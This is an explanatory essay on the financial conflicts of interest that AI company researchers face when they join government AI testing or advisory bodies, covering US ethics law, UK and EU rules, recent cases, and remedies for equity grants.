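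Testing unreleased models leaves more room for bias. A tester decides how long to keep trying to break a model's safeguards, and stopping after two days instead of five wouldn't show up as an error in the report. Outsiders usually can't repeat the test because they don't have the model.

Advice on rules, or on whether a company may release a model, is riskier still. It depends on judgement, so there is often no right answer to check it against, and delaying a release by three months could cost a company far more than an unflattering test result.

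### Section 208 and the employee's own finances

Section 208 of the US criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in official matters that affect their own finances. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the breach is wilful. The law covers staff at the US government's AI centre but not those at a private nonprofit such as METR, which has to write its own rules.

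The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains, with examples, the three conditions that decide whether the ban applies.

- The work must concern a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them. A regulation for meat-packing companies counts, but a broad health care reform doesn't. A safety rule for frontier AI developers would therefore probably count, while most open research wouldn't.
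- The employee must take part "personally and substantially". Giving advice, investigating and directly supervising a subordinate can all qualify, so a team leader can't solve the problem by handing the test to a junior colleague and directing it from behind.
- The matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the employee's finances. There has to be a real possibility of gain or loss, but its size doesn't matter.

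A test of a named company's model fairly clearly meets the first two conditions. It is less certain to meet the third if the results stay confidential and the company fixes the fault, but an ethics lawyer is unlikely to assume the condition is unmet when a release depends on the outcome.

The ban also covers the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a current employer, and any organisation with which the employee has an arrangement for future work. A researcher who is on leave from Anthropic, or has a guaranteed job to return to there, therefore has to treat Anthropic's finances as their own even if they have sold every share. University staff on leave are exempt when they work on general rules that affect their university no differently from others, but company staff aren't. The written right to return that protects a researcher's tax treatment thus makes it harder for a federal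 agency to give them useful work.

### Small holdings and waivers

Employees may ignore small holdings. The table shows the limits in the 2009 rules and the number of shares each would allow at $83 a share. Shares belonging to a spouse or minor child count toward the limits.

| Official work | Limit | Shares at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| A matter in which the company is a party, such as a test of its model | $15,000 across all parties | 180 |
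| A matter that affects the company but in which it isn't a party, such as a test of a rival's model | $25,000 across all affected companies | 301 |
| A general matter, such as a rule for AI developers | $25,000 in one company, $50,000 in all | 301 |

For company stock, the exemption applies only to publicly traded shares, so OpenAI stock doesn't qualify, however little it is worth. RSUs don't seem to qualify either, because the regulation's definition of a security lists common and preferred stock but not promises of future stock. Someone with 100 unvested RSUs might therefore need permission where someone with 100 publicly traded shares wouldn't need it.

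In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a drug advisory committee is reviewing a new lung cancer drug, and one member owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug on the market. The member may take part in the review because the holding is below the $25,000 limit. A researcher with $10.4 million in Anthropic units holds more than 400 times that limit, so the exemption wouldn't cover tests of models from OpenAI, a competitor.

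An agency can waive the ban for an individual employee if the employee fully discloses the interest and the appointing official then decides in writing that it isn't substantial enough to affect the employee's work. The official can weigh the interest's dollar value, its share of the person's wealth and how much discretion the job involves, but can't rely on the person's good character. In the worked example, the unvested units make up five-eighths of the equity, so a waiver for testing Anthropic is hard to justify honestly.

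The test for a waiver is easier for members of formal advisory committees who work for the government only part-time. The agency may grant one if its need for the person outweighs the possible conflict, and it may consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified. Very few people have trained a frontier model, so a senior researcher might qualify. An agency that can't employ a researcher as a tester could still ask for their advice a few days a month.

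### Outside pay and leaving payments

Section 209, the ban on outside pay that worried the US Tech Force's organisers, also bars companies from topping up a federal recruit's salary. *Supplementation of Salary*, a plain-language ethics page archived in 2008, gives the example of an executive who can't accept her former employer's offer to make up the difference between her old pay and her government salary.

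An exception to the ban in the United States Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lets employees stay in a former employer's genuine pension, profit-sharing, stock bonus or similar benefit plan. It is unclear whether an individually negotiated RSU grant qualifies, and a researcher on leave doesn't yet have a "former" employer. For standard grants, the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on RSUs is a safer guide.

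Section 209 also does not cover unpaid staff or special government employees, who may work up to 130 days in any 365-day period. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025), private employers may pay such staff for time they spend on government work. But these staff remain subject to section 208, so an adviser could legally draw an Anthropic salary and still be unable to advise on Anthropic.

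In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that section 209 didn't cover severance payments that Boeing employees received before joining the government. It reasoned that an unconditional payment made beforehand gives the old employer less influence over someone than a continuing salary supplement does. A company could therefore settle a researcher's equity grant in cash before they start the new job.

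A separate regulation limits that solution. *Extraordinary payments from former employers* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) bars anyone who receives such a payment from taking part for two years in matters to which the former employer is a party. An earlier edition (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005) sets the threshold at $10,000, in cash or investments. The rule applies to payments that a company decides on after learning of the government job and that fall outside its established pay programme. It covers an extra $50,000 that the board votes as a parting gift, but not normal severance.

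So if a company vested $10.4 million early as a special favour, the researcher would have to stay away from that company's models for two years, which is often the whole appointment, but could still help write rules for the entire industry. In the regulation's example, a former coal company employee can't rule on her old employer's duty to restore one mine but may help draft a law that covers every mine. This is the wrong way round for AI, because a financial stake can do the most harm when a researcher advises on rules.

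A company can avoid the two-year ban by writing early vesting into its standard terms before anyone applies for a government job, much as several Wall Street banks did. The Office of Government Ethics' *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2024) revised the government's conduct standards, so the recruiter should check the current wording before relying on these details.

### Selling shares without an immediate tax bill

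Vested shares are easier to handle because the researcher can usually sell them. A federal agency can require the sale if the conflict is serious enough. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a *certificate of divestiture* then lets the employee defer capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. Anyone who sells before receiving the certificate loses the deferral, and special government employees aren't eligible for one.

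Suppose an early Anthropic employee bought 75,000 shares at $2.91, the average exercise price of the company's options, and owes only capital gains tax on the increase. If they sold at $83, they would gain $6 million and owe about $1.4 million in federal tax. With the certificate, they would not owe that tax until they sold the replacement investments. Someone who received the same shares from RSUs has already paid income tax on their value at delivery, so the certificate would defer much less tax.

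A certificate of divestiture doesn't help with unvested RSUs, because the holder has no shares to sell and the certificate covers only capital gains. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) treats corporate employees' equity-related interests as a possible source of conflict in their own right. A federal recruit with unvested units can give them up, stay out of the affected work, seek a waiver, or ask the company to change the award. Many vested Anthropic shares also can't be sold for now, because they are under a lock-up that a certificate doesn't lift.

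### British and European rules

The UK AI Security Institute's staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code lets them own shares, but they must declare any holding, including a partner's or child's, that they could use their official position to benefit. They must not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments, and must follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing them.

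The Code sets no monetary limit like the American one, so the department decides case by case. This gives the institute room to design a sensible arrangement for unvested units, but candidates can't work out in advance what they will be allowed to keep, and should get a written decision before resigning. Britain has no general equivalent of the certificate of divestiture, so a forced sale can bring an immediate capital gains tax bill.

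The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models under the EU's AI Act, is stricter. It is part of the European Commission, whose Staff Regulations bar officials from handling matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. Officials also can't keep an interest large enough to impair their independence in a company under their institution's authority. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all fall under the AI Office's authority, so an official with a $10.4 million award from one of them might not be allowed to keep it, even if they stayed out of work involving that company.

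Commission staff also need permission to accept outside payments, except for work they did before their appointment. That exception is hard to apply to units that vest through continued service during the appointment. Members of the AI Act's scientific panel, outside experts who advise the Office, must be independent of every AI provider. A researcher moving to Brussels will probably have to settle the whole grant before arriving.

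### Three recent American cases

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, including at least $85 million of his own, according to Weiss (2025). Sacks also sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public (2025) reported, based on public documents, that he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

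Sacks had given up a great deal but kept some interests, and the White House issued him a waiver on 5 March 2025 under the provision for interests too small to affect an official's work. Outsiders could not verify the waiver's factual claims because his financial disclosure report wasn't public, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told reporters that he had received "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous analysis.

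A second case is closer to the position of someone who tests models. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) describes a waiver that let a Securities and Exchange Commission investigator keep stock in companies under investigation. The government blacked out the investigator's name, so the public can't link the holdings to the outcome of any case.

Johnson and Roberts (2026) report in *Top U.S. Health Official Backed a Medication Policy Shift* that Alicia Jackson publicly endorsed the removal of warnings from hormone treatments while she owned at least $115,000 of stock in a company that provides access to menopause treatments. Jackson runs a federal agency that funds medical technology. A different agency had decided to remove the warnings, but ethics experts still called her situation an "obvious conflict of interest". Her reported stake was worth about 1%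 of the unvested units in the worked example.

Criminal cases under section 208 are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement data, counted two prosecutions in the 2026 fiscal year as of August. For a shared body, a weak waiver is more likely to make the tested company's rivals, or the public, stop believing the body's results than to lead to a prosecution.

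### Recusal and disclosure

*Recusal* means staying out of any work that could affect one's investments. It costs nothing and leaves the equity grant unchanged, so it is the natural first choice at a body with plenty of other work. At a body that only tests models from four companies, a researcher recused from one company could still work on the other three, unless the researcher must also avoid that company's rivals, in which case there may be no work left.

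A researcher who is recused from running a test can still influence it. Someone who designs a general test of hacking ability could, even without meaning to, choose tasks on which their old company's models look safe. A colleague with no stake should approve the design before the body uses it on that company or its competitors.

Disclosure is even cheaper, but the researcher who discloses a stake still loses $1.04 million if the shares fall by 10%. It works reasonably well for open research, because a sceptical reader can check the experiment. With a confidential model test, the reader learns of a reason for doubt but has no way to resolve it. Disclosure alone also doesn't satisfy section 208. If a body does rely on it, the statement should give the company's name, the stake's rough value and the remaining vesting dates, since "holds equity in an AI developer" could describe $5,000 or $50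 million.

### Why a blind trust does little

In a *blind trust*, an independent manager controls someone's investments and doesn't tell them what it buys or sells. But the owner still knows what they put in. A researcher who places 75,000 Anthropic shares in a trust knows that a bad report about Anthropic could cost them money. For this reason, American rules generally disqualify officials from matters affecting the original asset until the manager tells them that it is gone or nearly worthless.

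If the manager of a blind trust sells all the researcher's shares in the first month, the conflict disappears, but the researcher could have sold them without a trust. Unvested RSUs usually can't go into a trust because equity plans forbid staff to transfer them. A blind trust is more useful to someone with many investments who wants to avoid learning about new conflicts later.

### Fixing the award's value in cash

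The company can instead cancel the 125,000 units on the day the researcher transfers and promise to pay their value in cash, which is $10,375,000 at $83 each. If it kept the original vesting dates, it would pay $1,037,500 a quarter for ten quarters.

The table compares this with keeping the units, in the simplified case where the share price changes only once, just after the transfer.

| Later share price | Value of the units, if kept | Fixed cash | Effect of the conversion on the company |
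|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | $5.2 million | $10.4 million | Pays $5.2 million more |
| $74.70 (10% fall) | $9.3 million | $10.4 million | Pays $1.0 million more |
| $83 | $10.4 million | $10.4 million | No difference |
| $91.30 (10% rise) | $11.4 million | $10.4 million | Pays $1.0 million less |
| $124.17 | $15.5 million | $10.4 million | Pays $5.1 million less |

With the value fixed, the researcher no longer gains from protecting the company's share price or from damaging a rival. The company's shareholders bear the risk of later price changes. If they don't want that risk, the company can sell 125,000 new shares on the transfer date and set the money aside, and the buyers then bear the risk.

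The researcher gives up any further rise in the share price, which some candidates won't accept. Someone who had converted at Anthropic's offer price would have missed a gain of $2.9 million by the close on 30 November. Candidates who expect the price to fall will be more willing to convert, and they may know something that investors don't. Using an average price over a period such as the 30 days after the agreement would make it harder to choose a favourable date. OpenAI can't do this until its shares trade.

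A fixed debt still ties the researcher to the company's survival. The federal rules describe a similar case, in which an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency is assessing Waste Management and is due a pension of $500 a month from it. His work is unlikely to affect the company's ability or willingness to pay, so section 208 doesn't disqualify him, though he should still consider whether people would question his impartiality. That reasoning is weaker when an AI company that loses money and depends on new investment owes the researcher $10.4 million. The company should place the whole sum with a bank at the start, which would also prevent it from delaying an instalment after a critical report.

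In the United States, quarterly payments during government service could look like outside pay, particularly if the company rewrote one person's grant to allow them. A single payment made beforehand fits the *Crandon* decision better, but it would trigger the two-year ban if it were a one-off arrangement. To avoid both problems, the company would have to offer the conversion in its standard grant terms and pay in full before the job starts. The researcher could then leave early, as with any lump sum. A British institute doesn't face these two rules and could use instalments.

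Converting the unvested units also leaves the researcher with 75,000 vested shares. A 10% fall in the share price would still cost them $622,500, so the researcher has to sell those shares too before testing the company's models.

### Exchanging the award for several companies' shares

Researchers could also swap the award for shares in several companies. Suppose a researcher exchanges $10.4 million in Anthropic units for equal stakes in five AI developers, about $2.1 million in each. A report that lowers one company's share price by 10% would then cost the researcher $207,500 instead of $1.04 million, and the researcher may recover some of that loss if customers move to the other four.

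But a new safety rule that lowered all five share prices by 10% would still cost the researcher the full $1.04 million. The basket weakens the incentive to favour one company but not the incentive to go easy on the industry. It would also worsen the conflict under American law, because the researcher would be over the small-holding limit in five companies instead of one. The exemption for funds that concentrate on a single industry only covers holdings of up to $50,000.

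A broadly diversified fund works much better, and the American exemption for such funds has no upper limit. If AI developers made up a tenth of the fund, a 10% fall in all their shares would cost the researcher about $104,000. The company could put the fixed cash sum straight into such a fund, so that the researcher keeps some investment growth over a long appointment. The researcher would then bear the risk of a general market fall, but a test report is unlikely to cause one.

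### Choosing a remedy for each kind of work

| Work | What to do with the equity | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | Keep the grant and disclose it | Someone without a stake approves any test designs |
| Testing models | Fix the unvested units in cash held by a bank, and sell vested shares | Until both are done, stay out of tests of the company and its rivals |
| Advising on rules or releases | Settle everything in cash or a diversified fund before starting | Resign, with no right to return |

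The terms in the strictest row will put off some good candidates. A body that can't fill a policy post on those terms can still ask company researchers to give technical evidence in public, as any legislature would, and leave the recommendation to people without a stake. The terms in the middle row are also hard for Anthropic staff to meet while their shares are locked up, so they might start with open research and move to testing later.

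None of these arrangements deals with the hope of being rehired. The researcher in the worked example could expect a multimillion-dollar joining grant from any frontier company after two years away, and may not want to annoy a future manager. In American law, section 208 applies once an employee is negotiating for a job or has arranged one, but not while they only hope for an offer. It therefore treats a guaranteed return as a conflict, even though the guarantee might make a researcher bolder because the company couldn't punish a harsh report by refusing to take them back.

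A shared body could ask its testers to wait a year after leaving before joining any company they have tested. This restriction would help a little, but it would make recruitment harder, and California courts would probably refuse to enforce it against the testers.

People may also distrust a researcher who no longer has any financial tie to a former employer. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), a former vice president of an electronics company takes a purchasing job at the Federal Aviation Administration. She has cut every financial link to the company and received no extraordinary payment from it, but she would still be right to expect people to doubt her impartiality if she handled its business.

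Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost his post four days after he began leading the US government's AI centre in April 2026. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, writes that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer. Khanna is a political opponent reporting what others believed, and the real reason may have been different. If hostility to the employer was the reason, selling shares wouldn't have saved Burns's job. A shared body can at least have people from different companies, and some from none, examine the evidence behind test results and sign the report together.
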